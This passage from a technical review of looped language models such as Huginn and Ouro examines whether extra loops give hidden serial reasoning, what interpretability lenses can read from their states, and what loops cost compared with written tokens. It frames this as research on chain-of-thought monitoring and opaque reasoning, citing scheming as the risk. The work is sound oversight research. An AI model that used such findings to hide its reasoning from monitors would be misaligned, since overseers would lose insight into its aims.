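In all six versions of the network task, the re-read model could follow longer chains than it had trained on, and the carry model could do so in three. Both failed on much longer chains. On inputs of 30 tokens, the re-read model got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. When Liang and colleagues replaced its working state with the state from a run on only the first 20 tokens of the same input, it got 84% of those steps right. The model had enough loops for these steps and could compute them, but the longer input had damaged the state they depended on.

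Small errors also accumulate. If a model gets each step wrong 2% of the time and never recovers, it completes 11 steps correctly in 80% of cases and 29 steps in 56%. Liang and colleagues found little sign that their models could recover from a mistake. Lower accuracy on longer chains may therefore be due to accumulated errors rather than insufficient depth.

A model can also answer correctly without working through every step. In another task, each step multiplies the current value by a number from the input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder modulo M. If M is 50 and the multipliers are 10 and then 5, a starting value s becomes 10s + 1 and then 50s + 6, which leaves a remainder of 6 whatever s was. The model can therefore ignore everything before those two steps. If M is prime, this happens only when a multiplier is a multiple of M, because multiplying different values by any other number leaves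 different remainders.

The re-read model managed longer chains for all five composite moduli but for only one of the three primes. The carry model failed on the primes and succeeded on several composites. With composite moduli, the models could answer correctly even when researchers could find little trace of the early intermediate values inside the models. A 20-step question may therefore test only the last few steps.

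### Huginn on school mathematics

Language models are harder to test because nobody knows exactly how many serial steps an ordinary question takes. Most questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, need at least a few steps of arithmetic. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* tested Huginn on these questions. To suppress written reasoning, it instructed the model to return only the final answer and included eight example questions in the prompt with answers but no working.

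| Loops | Layers in succession | GSM8K without written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 3.11% |
| 8 | 36 | 4.47% |
| 16 | 68 | 4.78% |
| 32 | 132 | 4.93% |
| 64 | 260 | 4.70% |
| 128 | 516 | 4.93% |
| 256 | 1,028 | 4.62% |

Of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, Huginn solved 41 with 4 loops, 65 with 32 and 61 with 256. Going from 4 loops to 256 made the model about fifty times deeper, and it solved 20 more problems. From 8 loops onwards, the differences are too small to draw conclusions from.

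With written steps, Huginn scored 24.87% under strict scoring, which requires the answer in a set format, and 38.13% under flexible scoring, which accepts the answer anywhere in the text. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* lists these scores for 64 loops, while Geiping and colleagues report them for 32. This discrepancy hardly affects the comparison, because Huginn scores below 5% without written steps at both loop counts.

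Geiping and colleagues report large gains from looping in a test where the model also wrote out its reasoning. On GSM8K, Huginn's score rose from 0% with one loop to 34.8% (strict) or 42.1% (flexible) with 32. The prompt included eight worked solutions, and the model wrote out a solution of its own. Geiping and colleagues describe Huginn as improving "entirely by reasoning in latent space", but in this test the loops improved an answer that also relied on written reasoning. These gains and the results above would both make sense if loops make each written step more reliable but can't replace the steps.

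More loops also improved Huginn's scores on multiple-choice tests, in which it writes nothing and the scoring program compares the probabilities it assigns to the options. Going from one loop to 32 raised its score from 29% to 65% on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a short description, and from 24% to 31% on MMLU. The largest gain was on the science test SciQ, from 47% to 94%. Geiping and colleagues describe SciQ as straightforward recall of facts, so the number of steps in a question can't explain why looping helped most there.

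Part of the gain from extra loops comes from comparing against a weak baseline. Huginn rarely ran a single loop in training, so its one-loop predictions are worse than those of a model built to be that shallow. Geiping and colleagues trained a shallow version of Huginn that passed through the middle block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, this version scored 73% on SciQ, while Huginn at the same stage scored 54% with one loop and 81% with 32. Most of that 27-point gain therefore disappears when Huginn is compared with a model trained to be shallow. Extra depth clearly helps Huginn reason in writing, though. On GSM8K with written steps, the shallow version scored about 2% and Huginn about 10% with flexible scoring.

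### Ouro with and without written steps

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) had models answer the first 200 GSM8K problems without written reasoning. Huginn got 5.5% right with 32 loops, in line with the earlier result. Ouro got 23% right with four loops, although it has less depth and fewer than half as many parameters. Depth therefore can't explain Ouro's higher score, which most likely comes from its much longer training.

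The table gives the smaller Ouro's scores by loop count. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions. The last column is for the Thinking version, which writes out long solutions to competition problems before answering.

| Loops | GSM8K, bare answers | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | OlympiadBench, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 55.2% | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 71.2% | 54.9% | 59.7% |
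| 3 | 22.5% | 74.1% | 59.5% | 70.7% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 74.3% | 60.9% | 71.6% |
| 8 | not reported | 71.6% | 58.2% | 66.8% |

Most of the improvement on GSM8K came with the second loop. The third and fourth together added only six correct answers out of 200. HellaSwag scores follow almost the same pattern, even though choosing a plausible continuation probably takes little serial reasoning. We therefore can't conclude from the GSM8K scores that Ouro used its loops to carry out successive arithmetic steps. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* suggests that some of the improvement from the second loop may reflect poor predictions after the first, although Ouro's training covered the output of every loop.

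Zhu and colleagues also compared subjects within MMLU. More loops helped a lot in subjects that rely on reasoning and only a little in those that rely on knowledge. This is better evidence that the loops contribute to reasoning than the overall scores are, but a question's subject is only a rough measure of how many reasoning steps it takes.

When Ouro can write out its reasoning, it scores about 43% on GSM8K after one loop and 75% to 77% after two to four. One loop with written steps is nearly twice as accurate as four loops without them. The scores come from separate tests, so the exact ratio may not mean much, but the gap is large. On these problems, Ouro benefits far more from writing out its reasoning than from another 72 layers of depth per token.

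The Thinking models write out their reasoning at every loop count, so their scores don't measure how well loops replace writing. The scores do show that extra loops can harm written reasoning. The larger Thinking model scored 76% on OlympiadBench with four loops and 39% with eight. The larger base model's score on MMLU fell only from 75% to 72% over the same range. The Thinking model's score probably fell more because its answers are longer. Slightly worse predictions at every token can ruin a long solution but matter less in a multiple-choice test.

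### Other explanations for the scores

Huginn's low score on GSM8K might have little to do with its loops. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* also tested the model on questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" without letting it write any steps. It got only 19% right with 16 loops, or 68 layers in succession. Two small operations shouldn't need more than 68 layers, so Huginn must have a weakness other than insufficient depth, and that weakness could also explain most of its failures on GSM8K.

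Missing knowledge can also look like a lack of reasoning. When Geiping and colleagues added a relevant fact to each question in OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, Huginn's score rose from 38% to 49% without any extra loops. More loops wouldn't have supplied the fact. In an experiment with invented biographies, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both store roughly two bits of information per parameter.

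The form of the prompt also matters, since a model that has mostly seen worked solutions may do badly when it has to give a bare answer. Ouro's training included questions both with and without written reasoning, so it had at least some practice giving bare answers. The scoring can fail too. An early version of the scoring program in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* expected a line break after the answer, but Huginn's tokenizer merges line breaks with other text, so the program gave Huginn 0%.

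Examples in the prompt can change how many loops a model appears to need. On ARC-Challenge, Huginn's accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, about 20 loops with one example, and 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples. The questions were equally hard each time, so the extra loops apparently helped the model use the examples. A score that keeps rising with the loop count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the questions require more steps.

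Some correct answers may come from memory. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* tested for this with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems. As the loop count increased, Ouro's score rose from 10% to 18% on the original problems and from 2.8% to 9.2% on 500 changed versions. Perhaps half of the correct answers to the original problems depended on Ouro having been trained on those problems or very similar ones. The gain from looping was nearly as large on the changed versions (6.4 points, compared with 8), so looping did more than improve recall.

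A flat score is also hard to interpret when the questions are short. With four loops, Huginn already has 20 layers in succession, which could be enough for a problem with three or four arithmetic steps. If so, more loops wouldn't improve its GSM8K score, even if they could help with a chain of 50 steps. The test is good evidence that Huginn needs written reasoning on ordinary school problems, but much weaker evidence about how long a chain its loop could learn to handle.

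### A time horizon for answers without reasoning

These scores mean little for oversight without a comparison with ordinary models, which also do some reasoning inside a forward pass. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* offers a way to make that comparison. It uses the ability to solve mathematics problems immediately as a rough measure of opaque reasoning, which it describes as an important risk factor for scheming, where an AI system hides its real aims from its overseers.

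The method comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and expresses a model's ability as a length of time, called its time horizon. Testers give the model problems that would take a person different amounts of time, and find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. To measure the time horizon without chain of thought, they make the model answer at once. For example, a hypothetical model that solved 80% of one-minute problems, 50% of three-minute problems and 20% of ten-minute problems would have a time horizon of three minutes.

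For the human times in Redwood Research's measurement, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a typical participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Redwood considers the estimates roughly reasonable but would have preferred to time real people. The problems are also fairly easy and all mathematical, so the results may not carry over to planning or deception.

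The time a person needs to solve a problem doesn't measure how many serial steps a model needs. Adding 32 three-digit numbers by hand could take several minutes, but adding them in pairs, in parallel, takes only five rounds. A model might also remember the answer to a problem that takes a person minutes to solve. A longer time horizon could therefore come from more knowledge or more parallel work, without any increase in the number of serial steps the model performs internally.

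This may not matter much for oversight. A developer who relies on reading the chain of thought wants to know how hard a problem the model can solve without one, whatever method it uses. A looped model's greater depth would be less of a worry if its horizon didn't exceed that of ordinary models that people already monitor. Testers would need to measure the horizon at several loop counts to find out how much of it comes from looping.

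### What a decisive test would control

To find out how much serial reasoning a model does in its loops, researchers would need a task in which every step matters. Composing permutations is a good choice, since applying the same permutations to two different starting arrangements never gives the same result. They would first train the model briefly to answer without written reasoning and check that it gets single steps right almost every time. They could then use the single-step error rate to estimate how far accuracy should fall on longer chains through accumulated mistakes alone. Only a steeper fall would suggest that the model was running out of depth.

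They would then vary the number of steps and the number of loops independently. The prompts should have the same length whatever the number of steps, because Liang and colleagues found that a longer input can itself damage a model's working state. Problems with fewer steps could, for instance, include operations that the question doesn't use. The problems should be new, so that the model can't have memorised them.

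Answers should be one token long, because the model gets a forward pass for each token of a longer answer and can use the earlier tokens to work out the later ones. The cache settings also need to stay the same, since shared cache slots would let a hidden calculation continue from one token to the next.

A test that compares loop counts has to keep everything else the same. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* is a good example, although it allowed up to 256 tokens of output. It tested Huginn on GSM8K with 4, 16, 32 and 64 loops, using the same questions, worked examples and settings, and always picked the most likely token. It also reset the random seed before every question, which matters because Huginn's working state starts as noise.

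The test also needs to compare each loop count with an ordinary model of the same depth, trained on the same data. Otherwise, an improvement from one loop to four might only show that the model's training hadn't prepared it to stop after one. Running every condition again with written steps would help separate questions the model can't work out internally from those it can't solve at all.

If the loops extend the hidden chain, the longest chain the model can follow reliably should grow with the loop count. It would grow in proportion if each loop performs a fixed number of steps, and much faster if the model has learned to combine steps in a balanced tree. If the model fails at the same length with 8 loops and with 32, the extra loops aren't adding usable serial depth, even if they raise its average score.

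## Reading what each loop iteration does

Suppose a looped model has to answer 2 × 3 + 1 without writing anything down. If it works in successive steps, it first computes 6, then uses that to compute 7. If it refines a single guess, it might start with a slight preference for small numbers and move closer to 7 with each iteration, without ever computing 6. Extra iterations can raise the test score either way, but only successive steps could replace the lines of a written calculation.

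Researchers read the model's state after each iteration to test whether it works in steps. If it does, the intermediate result should appear before the answer, and replacing that result with a different one should change the answer. Checking the order is easier than replacing the result but proves less, because a state can contain a result that the model never uses.

### Turning a hidden state into a word

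The logit lens takes a state from partway through a model and applies the normalisation step and matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every token. The scores rank the whole vocabulary, so researchers can follow a token such as "7" as it rises in the ranking. However, training doesn't usually prepare the middle states for that matrix, so a nonsensical ranking may only mean that the state is in a different format.

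The coda lens first runs a state through Huginn's two exit layers (the coda). At the end of an iteration, this gives the prediction Huginn would make if it stopped there. The lens is less reliable in the middle of the four-layer block, because the exit layers received only the fourth layer's output during training.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* used both lenses on arithmetic questions and got very different readings. In one example, the logit lens decoded the state after the fourth layer as "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same state as "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2". After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". Someone using one lens on one layer could therefore have concluded either that Huginn was working with numbers or that it wasn't.

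### Two-step arithmetic in Huginn

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* then looked for successive steps in 67 problems like 2 × 3 + 1, all of which Huginn had answered correctly. In each problem, the intermediate and final results were different single digits. The paper used the logit lens on the third layer and the coda lens on the fourth, the layers where each lens's readings made the most sense.

The intermediate and final results both climbed the ranking quickly in the first few iterations, with the final result generally ahead. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result should have climbed first. Around iteration 6, the two results swapped places in most problems. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* suggests that Huginn might be re-evaluating the answer at that point, but leaves the question open.

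This is only weak evidence against successive steps. Each iteration has four layers, so two small operations might fit into one or two iterations, and a reading taken once per iteration could miss their order. The study also used a poor comparison token, the word "the". Any digit becomes likelier once a model is predicting a number, so an unrelated digit would have been a better control. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* warns that a hidden chain could be too subtle or too spread out for its lenses. A failed probe doesn't rule out that the result is there in another form.

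Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, found more structure in the same model. They gave Huginn 260 questions with four options each and used the exit layers to read the probability of each option after each of 30 iterations. When asked what starfish are classified as, Huginn first spread its probability over all the options, then favoured *fish*, and finally switched to the right answer, *echinoderm*.

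Huginn made a lasting switch of this kind in 32% of cases. Of these switches, 72% were away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and 52% were to the right answer. Its preferences took 54% more iterations to stabilise when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

Cui and Ye describe this as search and backtracking, but Huginn could also be refining a single guess, with superficial associations dominating the early iterations and better evidence outweighing them later. Nothing in the readings shows that Huginn used its earlier preference for *fish* to arrive at *echinoderm*, as it would in a chain of steps.

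### Tokens that settle in the first iteration

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared eight models: Huginn, LoopUS, Parcae, Rec-OLMo and four versions of Ouro. They had each model write an answer, then found the loop iteration from which each token in the answer remained the model's top choice.

| Models | Answer tokens settled at iteration 1 | Iteration by which 90% had settled |
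|---|---|---|
| Four Ouro models, Parcae, Rec-OLMo | 76–89% | 2 or 3 in most tests, 5 at the latest |
| LoopUS | 33% | 2 |
| Huginn | 33% | 8 to 11 |

They ran Ouro for six iterations instead of its usual four, and Huginn for 16, half its average in training.

Ouro's later iterations matter more than they appear to in the first row. The smaller Thinking model solves hardly any OlympiadBench problems with one loop and most of them with four, even though 83% of its tokens on MATH competition problems settle at the first iteration. If one token in six would come out differently with a single loop, the chance of getting the same 20 tokens in a row is less than 3%. Some of the differences would only change the wording, but a long solution has many chances for a harmful one.

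The tokens that settle late may also be the important ones. Much of a written solution is easy to predict from the text so far, because it finishes a phrase or repeats a number from the line above. The result of a new calculation is harder to predict and could need several iterations.

Later iterations can also be useful at a token that has already settled. Suppose token 20 is obvious after one iteration. Iterations 2 to 4 still run, and they store keys and values that the same iterations can read at token 30. They could be combining two numbers from the question for a calculation ten tokens later. Olszowiec and colleagues ran every iteration at every token, and they acknowledge that their study doesn't show how stopping the loop early would affect later tokens.

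O'Neill and Reid (2026), in *Looped Latent Attention*, tested whether the stored states from different iterations are interchangeable. They kept only the last iteration's keys and values and made all four of Ouro's iterations use them. The smaller Ouro's score on GSM8K fell from 79% to zero. When they compressed the cache by the same amount but kept an approximate version for each iteration, the model scored 80%. The states are therefore not interchangeable in this set-up. But the first iteration had never read last-iteration states in training, so the collapse may come from that mismatch and doesn't prove that the missing states contained intermediate reasoning.

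Early settling may have more to do with training than with the task. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, trained small looped models to memorise facts about invented people. When training scored only the last loop's output, the facts became readable gradually. Models with eight loops needed about 3.9 loops to reach 95% of their final reading after memorising facts about 20,000 people, and 6.7 after memorising facts about 100,000. So a fact can appear late just because the model has memorised a lot, even without any chain of reasoning.

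When training scored every loop and each loop had its own output normalisation, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop, and the final result was the same. Ouro's training scored every loop, while Huginn's scored only the last one, which could explain part of the difference between the two models. It can't explain all of it, because Rec-OLMo was trained with random loop counts, as Huginn was, and still settles early.

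### Harder problems and extra iterations

Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no sign that the loop does more work on harder problems, as one might expect if it were doing the reasoning. The average number of times the top choice changed during the loop differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest MATH problems. Huginn was an exception on plain arithmetic, where changes per token rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

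However, the models could also write out their solutions. A model can solve a harder problem by writing a longer solution, with each token needing about as much computation as before. The extra computation then comes from the additional tokens, as it would in an ordinary transformer.

The results differ when the next token is itself the answer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tracks three short prompts through the larger Ouro. When the prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, *Paris* was the top choice by the end of the first loop. For the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the first loop contained only words such as *boots* and *shoe*, and *Italy* appeared in the second. For 47 + 38, *eighty* was readable from the second loop, but the full answer settled only in the fourth. These examples are hand-picked, but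 they suggest that Ouro uses more of its loop when it can't spread the work over several tokens.

How much the predictions change is a poor measure of how much reasoning is going on. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73–88% of the change came after the top choice had settled. Luo and Yu (2026) explain in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* how large changes can leave the answer the same. All the options may rise or fall together, the leading option may pull further ahead, or another option may gain too little to overtake it.

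For example, suppose option A has a score of 4 and option B a score of 2, and the scores then rise to 7 and 4. A's score changed by 3, which is more than its original lead of 2, but its lead grew to 3. On multiple-choice questions with Huginn and Ouro, Luo and Yu found that large changes were often harmless in this way. They also distinguish agreement with the final answer from correctness, since a loop can settle early on the wrong answer.

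### What a fixed point rules out

A loop reaches a fixed point when another iteration returns the same state. From then on, it can't carry out any more steps at that token. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, looked for fixed points by running four models for 128 iterations on GSM8K questions and measuring how far each earlier state was from the final one. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama converged quickly, but the smaller Ouro's state kept drifting.

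In the models that converged, each layer of the block had its own fixed point. After convergence, the state therefore still changes from layer to layer, but it goes through the same sequence in every iteration. This may be why the readings in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* rose and fell within each iteration.

Supplying the prompt again at each iteration helps a loop to settle. Blayney and colleagues explain this with a simplified version of the update:

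xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B e

Here xₜ is the state after t iterations, e is the encoded prompt, and A and B are matrices. If A shrinks the old state to a quarter of its size each iteration, about 0.1% of the starting state is left after five, while B e adds the same information about the prompt every time. The state therefore approaches a value that depends on the prompt and not on the starting state. If there is no fresh input and A leaves the old state unchanged, nothing in this equation makes the loop settle. The equation leaves out the nonlinear parts of the model, and it doesn't strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro because both rescale their states.

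A loop that settles this way should also recover from damage to its starting state, and Olszowiec and colleagues found that re-read loops do. Adding noise 50 times the size of the starting state had little effect on Huginn, Parcae or Rec-OLMo. Noise only four times the size of the state made the carry loops write broken or off-topic text, because they kept the prompt only in that state.

The point at which Huginn's internal representations settle suggests a rough limit on how much depth it uses. In Blayney and colleagues' tests on science questions, the representations improved for about ten iterations and then levelled off. Olszowiec and colleagues found that 90% of Huginn's tokens had settled by iterations 8 to 11. Ten iterations use a third of the depth available at 32. This estimate agrees with Huginn's GSM8K score, which is flat from eight iterations onwards. It applies only to ordinary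 questions, and a loop trained on longer chains might settle later.

A loop that settles into a fixed point may still have worked through several steps first. For example, it could follow a chain of five facts, one per iteration, and then preserve the answer. A fixed point also doesn't make a loop good at reasoning. Blayney and colleagues trained a set of small models and ran them for more iterations than in training. The stable models kept their accuracy but didn't necessarily improve, while an unstable one got worse. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether stability helps reasoning or restricts it.

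Each iteration also performs much the same operations. In Ouro, one loop resembles a whole pass through an ordinary Llama model, first combining information from different tokens and later working towards a prediction. Olszowiec and colleagues found that attention heads, the parts of a layer that choose which earlier tokens to read, keep their roles from one iteration to the next. This is compatible with refinement, but also with following a chain of facts, since that would repeat the same lookup with a different fact each time.

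### How Ouro and Huginn keep an intermediate concept

Wang and Reid used a third kind of lens, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later state changes when each number in an earlier state changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over 1,000 texts and uses the result to translate an earlier state into the format of a later one, which the output matrix can then decode. Wang and Reid made separate lenses for different iterations because a single lens for the whole model missed much of what the early iterations contained.

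In Ouro, the lens can track *Italy* within a loop but not from one loop to the next. When Wang and Reid translated the second loop's state into the third loop's format, only about a tenth of the expected signal for *Italy* remained, even though the third loop does represent *Italy*. They conclude that each loop turns its results into a state close to a next-token prediction, and that the next loop computes the concept again.

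Editing the states supports this. Wang and Reid took questions that depend on an intermediate concept, such as a country, and replaced that concept with another in Ouro's states. Ouro gave the answer for the new concept in 38% of trials when they did this in loops 2 to 4, and in 21% when they did it only in loop 2. In the failed trials, the new answer typically reached 7th place by the end of loop 2 but fell to 44th by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first. The later loops therefore did some work, but part of it repeated what an earlier loop had done.

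Huginn keeps a concept readable for much longer. When the prompt asks for the capital of the country famous for sushi, *Tokyo* is readable from the second or third iteration to the sixteenth. But the state doesn't store it throughout. When Wang and Reid cut off the prompt from the eighth iteration onwards, the median rank of the answer fell from 11th to 2,749th within one iteration.

Huginn always had the prompt in training, so cutting it off could simply have broken the model. Wang and Reid therefore also swapped the prompt for one that differed by one word. Huginn gave the answer to the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when it received that prompt only in the last few of 16 iterations. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one came close to the top within about four. So Huginn keeps recomputing these answers from the prompt, which takes only about four iterations.

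Both models seem to use much of their depth to recompute the same result. This could make the answer more reliable, but it doesn't lengthen the chain of reasoning. These questions need only one or two lookups, though, so we can't tell from them how the models would behave on questions that need ten.

### Changing an intermediate result

Activation patching replaces part of one run's state with the corresponding part of another's. Liang and colleagues point out that the patch should produce the result the new state implies. A wrong answer alone isn't enough, because almost any large change can damage a model.

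Massoli and colleagues ran the clearest test of this kind, using small looped models that Kohli and colleagues had trained on chains of facts. Each question named a starting item and ten relations to follow in order. The facts were in the model's weights, and neither the question nor the training target named the items in between. The model ran a four-layer block six times.

With simple classifiers, Massoli and colleagues could read the intermediate items from the states, and the items appeared in the order of the chain. They then patched one of them:

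1. They took two questions that had reached different items but had the same relations left to follow.
2. At one token in the first question, they replaced only the part of the state that represented the current item with the corresponding part from the second question.
3. They let the remaining iterations run and checked which chain the model followed.

Patching any of iterations 2 to 5 made the model give the answer implied by the new item in 79–97% of cases. Patches of the same size in random directions did this 68 to 82 percentage points less often. In another control, the new state came from a question that had reached the same item by a different route, and the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases. The effect therefore depended on which item the state represented.

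The items between the patch and the answer changed too. After one more iteration, each of the next two items matched the new chain in 81–98% of cases, the third in 31–71%, and the fourth hardly ever. A four-layer block could therefore carry a change forward by two or three steps in one iteration. This is strong evidence that a loop can learn to reason in successive steps and can cover more than one step per iteration.

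These models had a vocabulary of 217 tokens and learned only such chains, so the result may not carry over to a model trained on ordinary text. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) made similar swaps in models that produce a series of hidden states before they answer. It found a clear sign of step-by-step search in only one of the three variants it tested.

The evidence for Huginn and Ouro is much weaker. By swapping the intermediate concept on two-step questions, Wang and Reid could redirect Ouro's answer in 29% of trials and Huginn's in 6%. But Huginn answered only 28% of these questions correctly without the swap, so its low redirection rate may reflect weakness at the task. A more decisive test would be to train both models on longer chains until they were reliable, then patch an early result and check whether each later result changed in turn.

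### How much a readable state reveals

Cui and Ye argue that loops make hidden reasoning easier to read. Huginn was trained with many different loop counts, so its exit layers can turn the state after any iteration into a prediction. Cui and Ye conclude that looped models are a "uniquely transparent form of adaptive compute".

Wang and Reid found that, at the end of each loop, the next token the larger Ouro model would write could already be read from its state with an average probability of 61–65%. The same kind of reading in a middle layer of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, gave only 0.3%. But Ouro's states are readable mainly at the ends of its loops, since in the middle of a loop the top reading matched the next token at only 1–7% of positions.

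A list of likely next words is also much less informative than a written argument, because it shows some of the concepts involved but not how they are related. The readings for the starfish question show that Huginn's prediction changed from *fish* to *echinoderm*, but not why. A written answer could have included the claim that starfish have no backbone, and a reader could have checked whether that claim was true and supported the conclusion.

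A looped transformer passes its whole hidden state to the next iteration, while an ordinary transformer feeds only the written token back to its first layer. The word that a lens extracts from the looped state may be a small part of what the model uses.

A test like the one Engels and colleagues ran on DiffusionGemma could show how much this matters. It would replace the state at the end of each Ouro loop with a mixture of the eight most likely tokens decoded from it. If Ouro still solved problems that need all four loops, there would be a case for treating the ends of the loops as readable, which would shorten the longest hidden path in the larger version from 192 layers to about 48. If Ouro failed even after some training with the restriction, the loops must be passing on information that the decoded tokens leave out.

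The Jacobian lens can also miss information that a model is storing for later, because it measures how a state affects the model's current prediction. Wang and Reid asked the models to remember lists of 20 words, and the lens recovered an average of 2.4 words from Ouro and 1.8 from Huginn. Another way of reading the same states roughly doubled both figures, so the low numbers partly reflect the method. A plan that a model would act on only many tokens later could be just as hard to find.

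## Comparing the costs and uses of loops and tokens

In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced Loopie, an open looped model with 20 billion parameters, and then trained it to write solutions of up to 64,000 tokens. They would have had little reason to do this if extra loops could do the same work with fewer resources. Whether loops use fewer resources depends on which resource a developer is trying to save, and tokens also have uses unrelated to depth.

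### One more loop, layer or token

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) reports the compute needed to run an ordinary 20-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters and versions that loop its middle 16 layers. From these figures we can calculate how much compute an extra loop or an extra token needs when the text is 4,096 tokens long.

| Addition | New parameters | Computation (billion operations) | Cache | Delay |
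|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more loop of 16 layers | almost none | 2.4 for every token | 0.14 MB for every token | 16 layers per generated token |
| One more distinct layer | 57 million | 0.15 for every token | 0.009 MB for every token | 1 layer per generated token |
| One more written token | none | 3.1, once | 0.17 MB, once | 20 layers, once |

One more loop needs about the same computation, cache and time as sixteen distinct layers, so it saves only the storage for the layers' 909 million parameters, or 1.8 GB of weights.

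Comparing loops with tokens is harder, because the model runs each loop at every token, including the ones in the prompt. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, one more loop takes about 3,600 billion operations. With the same computation, the 20-layer model could write about 1,150 more tokens. Either option would add about 0.2 GB to the cache.

The extra tokens would add as many as 23,000 successive layers, and the extra loop only about 8,000. The difference comes from the prompt, which takes up two-thirds of the loop's computation but adds only 16 successive layers, because the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. Without the prompt, the same computation would add nearly the same number of successive layers either way. Writing takes longer, though, because the model has to run successive layers one after another. A developer who mainly wants quick replies might therefore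 prefer the loop, while one who wants the most serial depth for the money would have the model write more tokens.

High loop counts also reduce how many people a provider can serve at once. With eight loops, the example model runs 132 layers one after another, as Huginn does, and needs 6.4 times the computation per token. Its cache for a 4,096-token text grows from 0.7 to 4.7 GB, so an accelerator with 80 GB of memory can hold the caches for 16 such texts instead of 105.

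### The value of a repeated layer

To measure how much worse a model gets when repeated layers replace distinct ones, Schwethelm and colleagues trained models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 loops, all with an effective depth of 20. Each looped model had two entry layers, two exit layers and a shared block that became shorter as the loop count rose. At the same width, all four designs needed nearly the same computation per token. They did 116 training runs at six budgets, the largest about 50 times the smallest.

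The last column of the table gives each design's prediction error on new text at its best width and the largest budget.

| Loops | Looped layers | Distinct layers in total | Parameters at equal width | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 20 | 100% | 2.311 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 61% | 2.340 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 41% | 2.362 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 31% | 2.403 |

To turn these results into an exchange rate, Schwethelm and colleagues fitted one formula to all the runs:

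loss = E + A × (N₁ + r^φ × N₂)^−α + B × D^−β

N₁ is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, N₂ is the number in the looped block, r is the loop count and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants. The exponent φ measures how much repeating the block helps. Running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks if φ were 1, and the extra runs would add nothing if φ were 0.

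The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four runs of a block are therefore equivalent to 4^0.46, or about 1.9, distinct blocks, although they use as much computation as four. For example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion.

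The formula also implies that each loop adds less than the one before. The second run of a block adds 0.38 times as much as a distinct block would, and the eighth adds only about 0.15 times as much. If a developer has enough memory for more weights, distinct layers are the better choice, at least for predicting text.

But predicting text well is different from reasoning in many steps. All the models in this study had the same depth, so it measures what a model loses by sharing weights, not what it gains when loops make it deeper. When Schwethelm and colleagues refitted the formula to other tests, φ rose to 0.58 for factual knowledge and 0.71 for reading comprehension. On mathematics problems and simple reasoning tasks, changing the number of loops made no more difference than repeating the training run, so φ for reasoning is still unknown.

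More training did not close the gap in text prediction. At about 20 times the largest training budget in the main study, a model with four loops was still 0.061 behind the ordinary model, a gap within the range found in the smaller runs.

### Why some developers stop at two loops

*LoopCoder-v2* compares four coding models that differ only in loop count. Each has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real software.

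| Loops | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| 2 | 35.4% | 64.4% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 27.6% | 36.9% |
| 4 | 24.5% | 22.4% | 34.3% |

The second loop helped a great deal, and the third undid the gain. But these models loop in an unusual way to save time. For example, the second loop at token 20 starts from token 20's embedding and the state that the first loop produced at token 19. This lets the model run all its loops at once and avoid most of the delay of looping, but each loop has to use the previous token's state instead of the current token's own.

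*LoopCoder-v2* attributes the decline to this shift. The mismatch between neighbouring states stays about the same from loop to loop, while the benefit of another loop shrinks. After the second loop, successive updates also partly reverse each other. Since Huginn and Ouro have no such shift, the result doesn't show that they should stop at two loops.

The shift also limits hidden reasoning about the newest token, because information from that token goes through the shared layers only once before the model predicts the next one. Results from earlier tokens can go through one more loop for each token the model has processed since. So even with four loops, this design adds little depth for a step that depends on the token the model has just written.

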